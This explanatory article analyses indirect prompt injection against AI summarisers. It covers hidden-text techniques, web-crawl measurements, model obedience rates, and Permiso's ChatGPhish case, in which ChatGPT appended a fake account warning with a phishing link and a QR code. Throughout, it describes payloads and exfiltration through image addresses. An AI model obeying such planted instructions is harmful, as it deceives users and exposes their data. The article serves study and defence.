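# Prompt injection through AI tools that summarise or explain other people's content

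## How a tool that reads other people's text can be misled

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues text piece by piece and that people use to answer questions, translate and summarise. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them against the wishes of the developer or user. The name dates from 2022. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he took it from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text.

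In early examples of prompt injection, people typed the hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of what they named indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions sit in a web page, an email or a code file and reach the model when somebody else's application reads it. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models and also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions hidden from visitors to the page steered the chatbot, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. These were demonstrations on early products, without success rates, so they show that such attacks are possible but give little evidence of how often they work.

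Prompt injection can happen through any reading tool, meaning an application that uses a language model to summarise, explain or answer questions about third-party content. Third-party content is text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

### What happens after "summarise this page"

Suppose a browser has a side panel with a button that summarises the page on screen. When someone presses it, the application fetches the page from the site's server. The server sends a set of headers, which are fields that browsers process but never display, followed by a body written in HTML, the markup language of web pages.

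The application then has to convert the page into a form the model can read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) compare four common ways to do this: plain text with the markup removed, HTML with its tags and comments left in, the full server response including headers, and a snapshot that a browser produces after laying out the page. The choice determines how much hidden content reaches the model. It also affects the length of the input, since raw HTML is much longer than the words in it and can exceed a small model's input limit.

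Next the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It puts in the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then the page. The context often also includes the earlier conversation, stored notes about the user, or documents that a retrieval step has selected from a mailbox or a company's files. The model then writes its answer from this context.

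In the last step, many chat interfaces render Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, as live elements. If the answer contains the notation for an image, the interface may fetch that image from whatever address the model wrote, without the user clicking anything, and the address can carry data to the server. A link can send data the same way once the user clicks it. Greshake and colleagues noted that the visible words of a Markdown link can also disguise a suspicious address.

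The attacker has touched only the page. The application does the rest in the ordinary course of its work.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text. Developers put tags around the system instructions, the user's message and material from outside tools, and they train models to give outside material the least authority. But the tags don't always stop outside text from misleading the model.

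In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took ordinary web passages and wrapped each one in five different tags in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply, and tool output. They then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected the activations.

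The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the probability was 83%. It was still 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, which labelled all of it as the user's writing, so the style of the text had more effect than its label.

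A classifier of this sort detects information inside a model that the model may not act on. But Ye and colleagues also have behavioural evidence. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data through injected text, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where it measured the most. When they reworded hostile text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but dropping the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. For a reading tool, this implies that a sentence on a web page that sounds like a user's request can gain some of the user's authority, whatever tag surrounds it.

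This also distinguishes prompt injection from SQL injection, which works in a similar way but has a different fix. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a form field, and a carelessly written site pastes it into a command of its own. A developer can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database engine will then never run the text as a command, no matter what it contains.

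A language model has no second channel of that kind. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that inside the model there is only a "next token" to predict. Developers can train a model to favour instructions, or mark which part of the input is data, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. This is a judgement about how current models work rather than a proof, though the findings of Ye and colleagues fit it well.

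David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with extensive privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable and therefore thinks it is sensible to limit the damage that confusion can do.

### What counts as an injection

*SoK* (2026), a systematisation of the many forms the attack takes, sets out the standard definition. The context is a triple $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, with $s$ the developer's system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, stored memories. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ purely as material. An attacker with objective $O$ inserts a text $x$ into the context, an operation written $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$, and looks for the text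 that maximises the chance of a bad response $R$:

$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)=\mathrm{True}\right]$$

The judge returns "true" when the response meets the attacker's objective and in doing so breaks the developer's policy or departs from what the user wanted. The definition uses a probability because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. The supremum ranges over every possible text, but an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model follows the injected instructions, is measured on a finite list of attacks. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve.

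On this scheme, an injection is direct if $x$ is in the user's message and indirect if it is in the data. Placement usually shows who wrote the injection, but not always. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy a snippet from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions it contains. The scheme classes this as direct because the snippet is in the user's message, but for the person harmed it is indirect, because a stranger wrote the text and the user only asked the model to read it. Authorship is therefore a better guide than placement for tools that read other people's text.

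Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make the model break its vendor's rules and the usual harm is to the vendor's reputation. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it can harm their own users. The techniques can overlap. Greshake and colleagues, for example, used jailbreak phrasing in some of their indirect attacks.

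Three pages test where the boundary runs.

A summary can misinform the user without any prompt injection. If a shop's web page falsely claims that the shop won an award, a summary that repeats the claim is still correct as a summary, because the page contains it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case that is an injection, in which a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice and text inside the invoice instructs the model to report $50. If the sender had simply printed a total of $50, it would have been an ordinary false invoice.

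Suppose a page's author asks AI tools to quote it accurately. This is an instruction to the model in third-party content, but the user wants accuracy anyway, so a model that follows it goes against nobody's wishes. The definition therefore does not count it as prompt injection. It would count an instruction to treat the page as the sole authority on its subject and distrust other sources, because a user who asked for a fair answer would get a slanted one. Khodayari and colleagues instead count any text that functions as an instruction to an automated system, whoever benefits, and exclude text that merely quotes or explains such instructions. Their totals therefore include notices by site owners who want to keep scrapers off their content.

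A page containing an instruction to add a link to the summary is a clear case of prompt injection. If the model obeys, the link appears in the output of a tool the user trusts, although neither the user nor the developer asked for it. If the model instead reports that the page instructs AI tools to add a link, it has treated the instruction as content to summarise, and the attack has failed.

All three verdicts depend on what the user wanted, which can't be learned by inspecting the page. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to a given address. A user who asks for a summary expects it to mention that instruction. A user who asks an agent, a model that can act through tools, to carry out the document's instructions has made the same sentence a legitimate command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reaches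 a similar view through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which cover the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Supplying facts for a summary doesn't give a page's author the right to direct the reader's assistant.

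SQL injection is also easier to deal with because the grammar of a database language fixes what a command is, whereas the same words in English can be a command or ordinary text.

### What the visitor sees and what the model reads

A person looking at a web page sees the rendered result, but the model may receive much more, including HTML comments, headers, and metadata meant for search engines and messaging app previews. An author can also hide text in the rendered part of a page by matching the text's colour to the background, shrinking it to a pixel, pushing it outside the visible area or covering it with another element.

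Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections on the public web. About 70% were in places that browsers never render, and most of the rest used one of the concealment tricks, so the person who presses "summarise" usually can't see them.

Text extraction can make this worse. Converting a page to plain text does remove the headers, but it also removes the styling that shows a white sentence on a white background was hidden. The model then receives that sentence as ordinary text. Khodayari and colleagues found in their summarising tests that models obeyed injections most often when the page was in plain text.

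A tool that reads only what the visitor sees would be safer, but it could still be misled, because an attacker doesn't have to hide the injected text. Chang and colleagues classified six documented attacks on real products, and in five of them the text was in plain view. They picked the six for variety, so the ratio is not a good estimate of how common visible injections are. People ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the whole page, which makes them unlikely to notice an instruction in the eleventh paragraph.

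### Willison's three-part combination

According to Willison's 2025 post, an injection can lead to theft when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker's text, included in the content, instructs the model to find the private data and send it out. Security specialists call sending private data to someone with no right to it exfiltration. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

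A reading tool always handles untrusted content, and the private data at risk may be nothing more than the conversation so far. Developers overlook the tool's ability to send data out, because a tool that only writes answers doesn't seem to communicate with anyone. Willison counts image loading and clickable links as ways to send data out, so any interface that renders them has this ability. He also observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data would take. The model may then still follow instructions in the untrusted content, but it can't send the data anywhere.

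The rule covers only theft, as Willison himself says, and other things can go wrong. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results and to favour a chosen political side, and they describe attacks that hide particular sources from the user. These attacks don't need access to private data or a way to send it out, and neither does a link to a fraudulent login page, where users enter their passwords themselves.

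Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, measured a less visible harm of this sort. They studied assistants that recommend products or services, and let a seller control only the text attached to its own offer. In that text, the seller told the assistant in general terms to favour the offer, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and propose help with the next steps. The seller never saw the user's data, and the assistant gained no permissions. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of runs in which the user chose the seller's offer rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral text. Language models played the users, and every offer met the user's core requirements, so there is little reason to expect gains that large among real shoppers. No data left the system, and a check for the three-part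 combination would have found nothing wrong.

### Five questions for any deployment

Chang and colleagues write that an email assistant with a long-term memory faces very different injections from a tool that summarises one document and retains nothing from it. Five questions cover most of the difference.

1. Who can write what the tool reads? On the open web it is anyone with a site, and with email anyone who has the address. Inside a company the circle is smaller, but colleagues can attack too, and an outsider who tampers with a trusted document inherits the trust that the system gives it.

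2. What private data shares the context? It can be closer than it looks. In one case that Chang and colleagues describe, a user asked about a single customer in a spreadsheet, and an instruction in one cell had the model gather data from the other customers' rows. The document under discussion was itself the private data.

3. Where does the output go? In the same case the model produced only text. The text contained a control sequence, the terminal program that displayed it interpreted the sequence, and a network request went out with the customers' data inside. Output can also become another model's input, which makes a second-order injection possible: Greshake and colleagues built a mock email assistant that passed hostile instructions on to the user's contacts.

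4. What can the tool do without asking? David C's advice is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to the level of that somebody. A stranger's email would then get a stranger's permissions.

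5. How long does the effect last, and how many people does it reach? Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks into those that play out within one call to the model, those that last for a session, those that persist across sessions through stored memory, and a slower class that includes flaws planted in training data. Memory is the step to watch for in a reading tool. Greshake and colleagues reset a mock assistant after an attack and it behaved normally, until the user asked it to recall the last conversation and the stored instructions took hold again. Reach varies just as much, from the one recipient of a hostile email to everybody who asks for a summary of a popular page.

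## Hidden instructions on the public web, and how often summarisers obey them

Anyone with a website can write instructions for the models that read it, but until recently the evidence that people do so was mostly anecdotal. Khodayari and colleagues searched systematically for such instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

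Running a machine-learning detector over that much text would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for fixed phrases. They took typical prompt-injection phrases from earlier research and added variants using synonyms, for a total of 3,963. A match alone is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped matches that appeared in the same context, opened representative pages in a browser, and read the remaining cases one by one. They kept 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, or 43%. Matches in response headers were all accepted as genuine, on the reasonable assumption that no standard header contains such a phrase.

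The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about one URL in 124,000. Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The additional injections are useful for describing what injections look like, but not for estimating how common they are, because these queries returned only material that matched the phrases.

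Even the Common Crawl figure is a minimum. The search would have missed text in images, most text in other languages, unusual phrasings, and anything behind a login. A site can also serve AI tools a different page from the one it serves to crawlers.

### Who writes the instructions, and what they want

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl, more than half of them in headers. Another 17.6% came from people who publish on someone else's platform, for example in job advertisements. The remaining 1.8% came from users who leave comments or forum posts. There were only 220 of these, but they appeared on 81 hosts, and they are the cases in which a stranger can misuse a page that readers have reason to trust.

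The wording is very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of all cases. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is a request for random numbers. The next is a request for a story on a given subject, which appears on 1,463 pages on just two hosts. All 540 pages with an instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic are on a single host. Page counts like these can reflect one person's decision about a site template, so they are a poor measure of how many people are planting injections.

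Much of the text is also old. About two thirds of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

The reviewers labelled each injection by its apparent aim. An injection could get several labels, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless output |
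| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse this text or train on it |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase, or visit a monitored address |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, cite or recommend something |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

For someone who only wants a summary, disruption is mostly a nuisance, because nobody will mistake a page of random numbers for a summary. The reputation group is more concerning, because a summary with unearned praise still looks like a summary. This group includes 1,040 injections that promote content or a product and 502 that demand a positive review. Only 48 promote a job candidate, which is surprisingly few given how much attention hidden text in CVs has received, but people send most CVs directly to employers, where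 a web crawl would not find them.

### Signs of real attackers

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for well-known prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage as part of the page's narrative or out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small category of malicious prompts aimed at stealing data or deleting files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

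Google gives no absolute numbers, so the 32% increase could mean 1,000 cases becoming 1,320, or 13 becoming 17. The thirteen data-theft prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found suggest that the smaller numbers are plausible. Google also saw very little use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

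The most convincing case of a financially motivated criminal using hidden instructions comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it, using different hiding places and encodings in the hope that one would get through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

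The report also describes twelve other cases. In the one closer to a summariser's situation, the footer of a site impersonating a betting platform contained plain-text instructions for models to recommend it as the only trusted source. Another site had a hidden request to send $5,000 through PayPal. That site is also one of the ten that Sewani lists in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for Forcepoint, another security company. Because the two lists overlap, their totals shouldn't be added together.

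Sewani considers the PayPal request a ready-to-use attack because it specifies the amount and every step, but it could equally be a joke. Neither report shows that anybody lost money, and both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

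Estimates also differ on how much of this text is hidden. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages that had an injection in an ordinary HTML element and checked the text's size, colour and position. Of 4,608 such injections, 2,703 were invisible and 236 were visible. Most of the others were no longer on the page. The invisible injections and those in headers, comments and metadata, which visitors also don't see, made up 87% of the whole collection.

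In Unit 42's data, by contrast, visible plain text is the most common method, at 37.8%. The two samples differ too much to compare directly. One comes from a crawl plus server searches that turned up thousands of headers, and the other from a security company's own monitoring, reported as percentages without totals. Unit 42 also counts footer text as visible, even though it says visitors usually overlook it. Either way, a tool that strips out hidden text would still let some injections through.

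### Site owners who do it on purpose

"Attacker" is a poor description of many people who write these instructions. Eric Bailey, who blogs about web accessibility, says he hid instructions on his own site because he wanted a text equivalent of Nightshade, a tool that alters images to damage the models that train on them. He planned to end each post with a sentence asking the model to print one word a hundred thousand times, which would cost the scraper's operator money and might crash the model. He hid the sentence from screen readers so that it wouldn't bother blind visitors.

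The blog Go Make Things then adopted the idea, requesting a sea shanty. Its author had found the alternatives hopeless. A site can ask crawlers to stay away, or block them by name and network address, but a blocklist never stays current because the names and addresses change and new bots keep appearing.

Unit 42 lists Bailey's site among its detections, in the lowest severity class. Sewani is harsher and calls the people behind all ten of his examples attackers. One example is a hidden notice claiming that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page and asking them to write a poem about corn instead. Another, in a site's footer, asks models to credit a named person, mention his consulting work and keep repeating the word "cows". These look much more like Bailey's project than like crime. Sewani also argues that templates shared across several domains suggest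 organised tooling, but the history of Go Make Things suggests a more ordinary explanation, that bloggers copy each other.

Other site owners write instructions to AI systems for reasons other than getting money from scrapers. Some employers put them in job advertisements to expose applicants who let an AI system write the application. Google found authors who welcome AI summaries and only ask the model to add relevant context for readers. Unit 42's own article has a visible directive near the top telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Khodayari and colleagues count any text that functions as an instruction to a machine as an injection, so that directive would qualify, though most people asking for a summary of the article would be glad of it.

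Hidden text has a weakness as a defence against scraping. A scraper that only stores pages for later training doesn't run a language model while it collects them, so the text has no model to disrupt. The same text also reaches a reader's summariser, which does run one, so someone who likes Bailey's writing and asks for a summary may be the person who gets the garbage.

In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus ran a small field test of whether crawlers react to prompts planted on web pages. The prompts asked visiting agents to request a particular address and include their own name. None of the 47 requests he tabulated did both, and ten had the right address without a real name. In some of those ten, OpenAI's crawler sent the unfilled placeholder instead of its name. A program that collects anything resembling a link would do the same, so these partial hits are weak evidence that a model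 followed the instructions.

Good intentions don't always protect people who hide text for AI readers. Search Engine Journal reports that a man hid such text in a court filing and later called it an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The text had no effect, but he was still found to have acted improperly.

### The summarising test

To find out how often models obey injected prompts, Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, picked 100 of the rest at random, and took one page for each. They converted every page into plain text, HTML, the full server response and a browser snapshot, then asked 13 models to summarise each version, for a total of 5,200 runs. They checked by hand whether each answer followed the injected instruction instead of summarising and whether it pointed out the injection.

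The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The form of the page made a large difference:

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the plain-text result to the loss of markup and styling that would have shown the model that a sentence was hidden. A snapshot preserves some of that structure.

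The low rates for HTML and full responses partly reflect failed runs, because some of these long inputs exceeded a model's limit and produced no summary. Counting only completed runs raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and for full responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%. That correction is probably too small, because long inputs caused the most trouble for the small models, which also obeyed hidden instructions most often. Still, closing the gap with plain text would take a far bigger correction.

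The 3.9% figure may also understate the danger of plain text. Conversion to text deletes the headers, so a prompt in a header never reaches the model. Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many of their 100 prompts disappeared this way. If half did, the models obeyed nearly 8% of the prompts they received.

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) obeyed in 4.2% of runs overall and in 8.0% of runs on plain text. The medium and large open models and the two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, all fell between 2.4% and 3.4% on plain text. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the large models obeyed slightly more often than the medium ones (1.2% against 0.6% overall). But these percentages rest on few cases, with the closed models obeying only five times in 800 runs, and the large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024, so the order of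 the larger models means little.

Closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German or by returning the requested output along with a warning. Such a warning could help a human reader but might not help a program that passes the answer on to another system.

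In 2025, *Hidden prompt injection*, from the trade publication Search Engine Land, described hidden prompts as a trick that AI had outgrown and claimed that language models block them. This is nearly right for crude prompts and the stronger models. But the prompts still succeeded two or three times in a hundred on plain text, and the test doesn't show how the same models would handle a carefully written prompt.

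### A test with much higher rates

Verma and Yadav got very different numbers in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025). They built 282 web pages, half clean and half with an injection in one of eight hiding places, chosen at random for each page. They gave two models the HTML and visible text of every page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed the injection on 41 of 140 pages (29.3%) and Google's Gemma 9B IT on 22 of 140 (15.7%).

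The hidden instruction in their example asked for a summary in the style of a pirate, and the model they quote wrote one. This request is much smaller than most on the real web, where almost every injection tries to replace the task altogether. A model may not treat adopting a tone as conflicting with summarising a page. Changing the language and changing the style, two of the things models did in the six runs where they recognised the injection but still obeyed it, are changes of the same kind.

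The pages probably also made the summarisers more likely to obey. The quoted summary of the clean version of that example described its customer reviews as meaningless business jargon. If much of the test set was filler like this, the hidden instruction may have been the only meaningful sentence on the page.

Four of the eight hiding places ever worked: the page's metadata, HTML comments, fully transparent text, and (twice) a script. Text that the styling removed from the display never worked, although it was still in the HTML. This is probably because the usual ways of extracting visible text in a browser leave out removed text but include transparent text. Transparent instructions would then have reached the model twice, once in the HTML and again in the extracted text, where they looked like ordinary content. If so, this agrees with what Khodayari and colleagues found about plain text.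 Metadata may have worked because Verma and Yadav used the description field, where a site normally puts a short summary of itself and where a summariser would naturally look.

The 29% figure comes from two models and artificial pages, so it is no better than 1.6% as an estimate for real products. The comparison does show how much the rate depends on the injected instruction and how the test presents it.

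### A million random reads and a thousand directed ones

Suppose a summariser reads $N$ pages, a share $q$ of them contain an injection, and the model obeys a share $r$ of those injections. The expected number of hijacked summaries is then $N \times q \times r$.

For a million URLs picked at random from Common Crawl, $q$ is 9,676 divided by 1.2 billion, or about 0.000008. The tool meets about eight injected pages. With the plain-text rate of 3.9%, the result is

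$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \times 0.039 \approx 0.31$$

or about one hijacked summary for every three million pages. For small models on plain text it would be 0.65 per million, and for HTML across all models 0.09. Since most injections ask for nonsense, the number of summaries that are hijacked and also believable is lower still.

Now suppose an attacker gets 1,000 people to summarise one particular page, perhaps by placing it high in search results or sending out a link. Every read now meets the injection, so $q$ is 1:

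$$1{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.039 = 39$$

Thirty-nine people would get a summary written as the attacker wanted, perhaps with a phishing link. Someone would have to read about 124 million random pages to encounter an injection 1,000 times.

This calculation assumes that people read URLs at random, which they don't. Popular sites had fewer injections, so a typical reader probably meets fewer than eight per million, although job boards and shopping sites had elevated rates even near the top of the popularity ranking. The calculation also applies 3.9%, an average over 100 distinct prompts, to real pages, where a few templates dominate. Finally, it assumes the Common Crawl count is complete. If the search found only a tenth of the injections, the first result would rise to about three per million and the second wouldn't change.

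The weakest assumption is that each of the 1,000 readers has an independent 3.9% chance of being misled. They are all summarising the same page, many with the same product, and a prompt that works on a model once will often work on it again. The true number is therefore more likely to be close to zero or in the hundreds than close to 39, and the attacker can find out which before publishing the page.

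### Why a skilled attacker can do better

The average success rate of prompts found in the wild measures how well those prompts work, and the people who wrote them mostly weren't trying very hard. They wrote for any model that might read the page, usually with no way to see the result. Many wanted to annoy scrapers and had no particular product in mind.

Someone attacking a specific summariser can write fifty versions of a hidden instruction, try each one on the product, and publish the best. If 4 of 100 prompts always work on a certain model and the other 96 never do, the measured success rate is 4%, but an attacker who tests them first will pick one of the four and succeed every time. This is why the standard definition of the attack concerns the best possible text, and a random sample of crude prompts may contain nothing close to it.

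Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* is an example of what preparation can achieve. In a Forcepoint laboratory, he tested one unprotected email summariser, fixing the criteria for success in advance and sending it harmless emails and emails with a hidden instruction. The instruction took over the summary in every run. A vendor's finished product would normally have some filtering or other safeguards, so this result, like the 3.9%, can't be generalised to real-world use. But the hiding methods were common HTML techniques of the kind bloggers use against scrapers.

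## Page summaries that carry an attacker's link: ChatGPT in 2026

Unlike Gibney's test summariser, ChatGPT has several safeguards. In spring 2026, researchers at Permiso, an identity-security software company, still got it to print a false security warning underneath an accurate summary. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, describes the tests and includes screenshots of the answers.

### What Permiso did

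Permiso first targeted a README, the introductory page of a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. It added a few lines telling any model that summarised the page to give a normal summary and then an account notice with a link. A tester playing the victim opened the page in Firefox and chose the menu option that has ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a live link to a site the researchers had chosen.

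The added lines presented all this as a formatting rule. Like Verma and Yadav's pirate-style instruction, they still let the model do what the user had asked, which may have made it less likely to treat them as hostile. The result is also more deceptive, because a correct summary gives the reader a reason to believe the lines below it.

In the second test, the notice contained a QR code. The researchers had stored the image in Amazon's cloud, and ChatGPT's interface fetched it and displayed it in the answer. Hovering over a link shows where it leads, and a company's security software can block a known bad address, but neither helps once the user scans the code with a phone. Permiso also lists password managers among the defences that a QR code avoids. That is true of a password manager on the computer, but one on the phone also won't fill in a password on a site that doesn't match the saved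 one.

The third test used an image address from a link-shortening service, which forwarded the request to the researchers' server. The server logged a visit when ChatGPT displayed the answer.

Finally, the researchers put the same kind of text near the bottom of a landing page about Kosovo on their own server, to check that the effect didn't depend on GitHub. The link and QR code appeared again. In one screenshot, the link appears as an additional resource instead of an account warning, which is less alarming but also gives a reader less reason to doubt the link.

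Permiso doesn't give a success rate or say how many attempts each screenshot took, whether any failed, or which model was answering. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. The screenshots show little more than that each version of the attack worked on the live product at least once. The attacker has to own the page or be able to write on it, so Permiso's claim that "any web page" can carry the attack needs qualifying. A comment under a popular article would be a more worrying route, but Permiso didn't test one.

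### Why the browser was not at fault

When someone chooses "Summarize Page", Firefox sends the page content, a prompt and the page title to the chatbot's provider, according to Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox*. ChatGPT, not Firefox, writes the answer and controls how links are displayed. Another browser with the same button, or a person copying the page by hand, would deliver the same text. Firefox could try to remove hostile sentences before sending the page, but it would have to distinguish instructions from ordinary prose, which the model already fails to do.

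How the page text reaches ChatGPT may still matter. Mozilla's description suggests that it arrives together with the user's request. If both are in the user's message, the case resembles the pasted snippets that Greshake and colleagues described, except that the browser does the pasting. A browser can help by marking where the request ends and the page begins, but OpenAI decides how much authority the page gets.

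### Two separate faults

The attack worked only because the model followed an instruction in a page it was supposed to summarise, and the interface then displayed the page's link and image as if they were ChatGPT's own. If the model had ignored the instruction, there would have been nothing to display. The false warning would still have appeared if the interface had labelled the link as coming from the README, but users would have had a strong clue to its origin.

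Permiso thinks the second fault is the more important one. A warning about the reader's ChatGPT account would look absurd in the README, because a code project's author has no way of knowing about that account. When ChatGPT repeats the warning, it appears where a user might expect a real one and gains the product's credibility.

In TechNadu's interview *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, the Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti argues that untrusted text is already well known to influence models, so the useful question is what happens afterwards. He doesn't believe better models or detectors can solve the problem alone, because an attacker needs only one way past them. He would rather the interface tracked where content came from. He says it should make links from a summarised page look different from links the assistant supplies,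 not load the page's images automatically, and treat QR codes as web addresses.

This is harder than it sounds, because the answer reaches the interface as a single piece of Markdown, which doesn't show whether the model copied a link from the page or supplied it from elsewhere. The interface could recover much of this information by comparing the addresses in the answer with those in the page and labelling the matches. It would have labelled Permiso's links, which the model copied unchanged. Links that a reader wants, such as a download page mentioned in the README, would get the same label, but the label would be accurate and do little harm.

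However, a false warning could give the reader a telephone number to ring instead of a link, and no rule about links or images would apply. Fixing the display makes the attack less convincing, but the model can still write what the page's author wants.

### What an image reveals when it loads

When a page includes an image from another site, the browser requests it from that site's server without the user clicking anything. The request reveals the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection and often their approximate location or employer. It also reveals the browser and operating system, and sometimes the page where the image appears. The time of the request shows when ChatGPT displayed the answer.

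How much an attacker gains from the image depends on who runs the page. The owner of an ordinary website already sees the IP address and browser of everyone who visits, so the image adds only that a visitor used ChatGPT to summarise the page, and when. The author of a README on GitHub doesn't normally get a log of its readers, so there the image provides new information. Permiso suggests that an attacker could use it to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page and then prepare a more targeted attack. The attacker would have to connect the request to that person, for example by sending the page to nobody else.

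The image in Permiso's tests couldn't reveal the conversation, because the researchers had fixed its address in advance. To steal text from a chat, an injection must get the model to write that text into the image's address. Willison described this technique in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023), and attackers have also aimed it at assistants on code-hosting sites. The phrase "data exfiltration" in the title of Permiso's first report to OpenAI therefore overstates what these tests showed.

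### OpenAI's check on addresses

By then, OpenAI had been working for more than two years to stop data theft through image addresses. Security researcher Johann Rehberger recounts the history in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He reported the technique to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, Rehberger found ways around it, and OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025.

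OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains how ChatGPT currently checks links. An OpenAI crawler records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, it looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT may load it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a secret from the present conversation. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user before opening the address.

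OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it inadequate, partly because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere. Permiso's tests illustrate the difficulty, since one image came from Amazon's storage service and another went through a link shortener, services that many legitimate pages also use.

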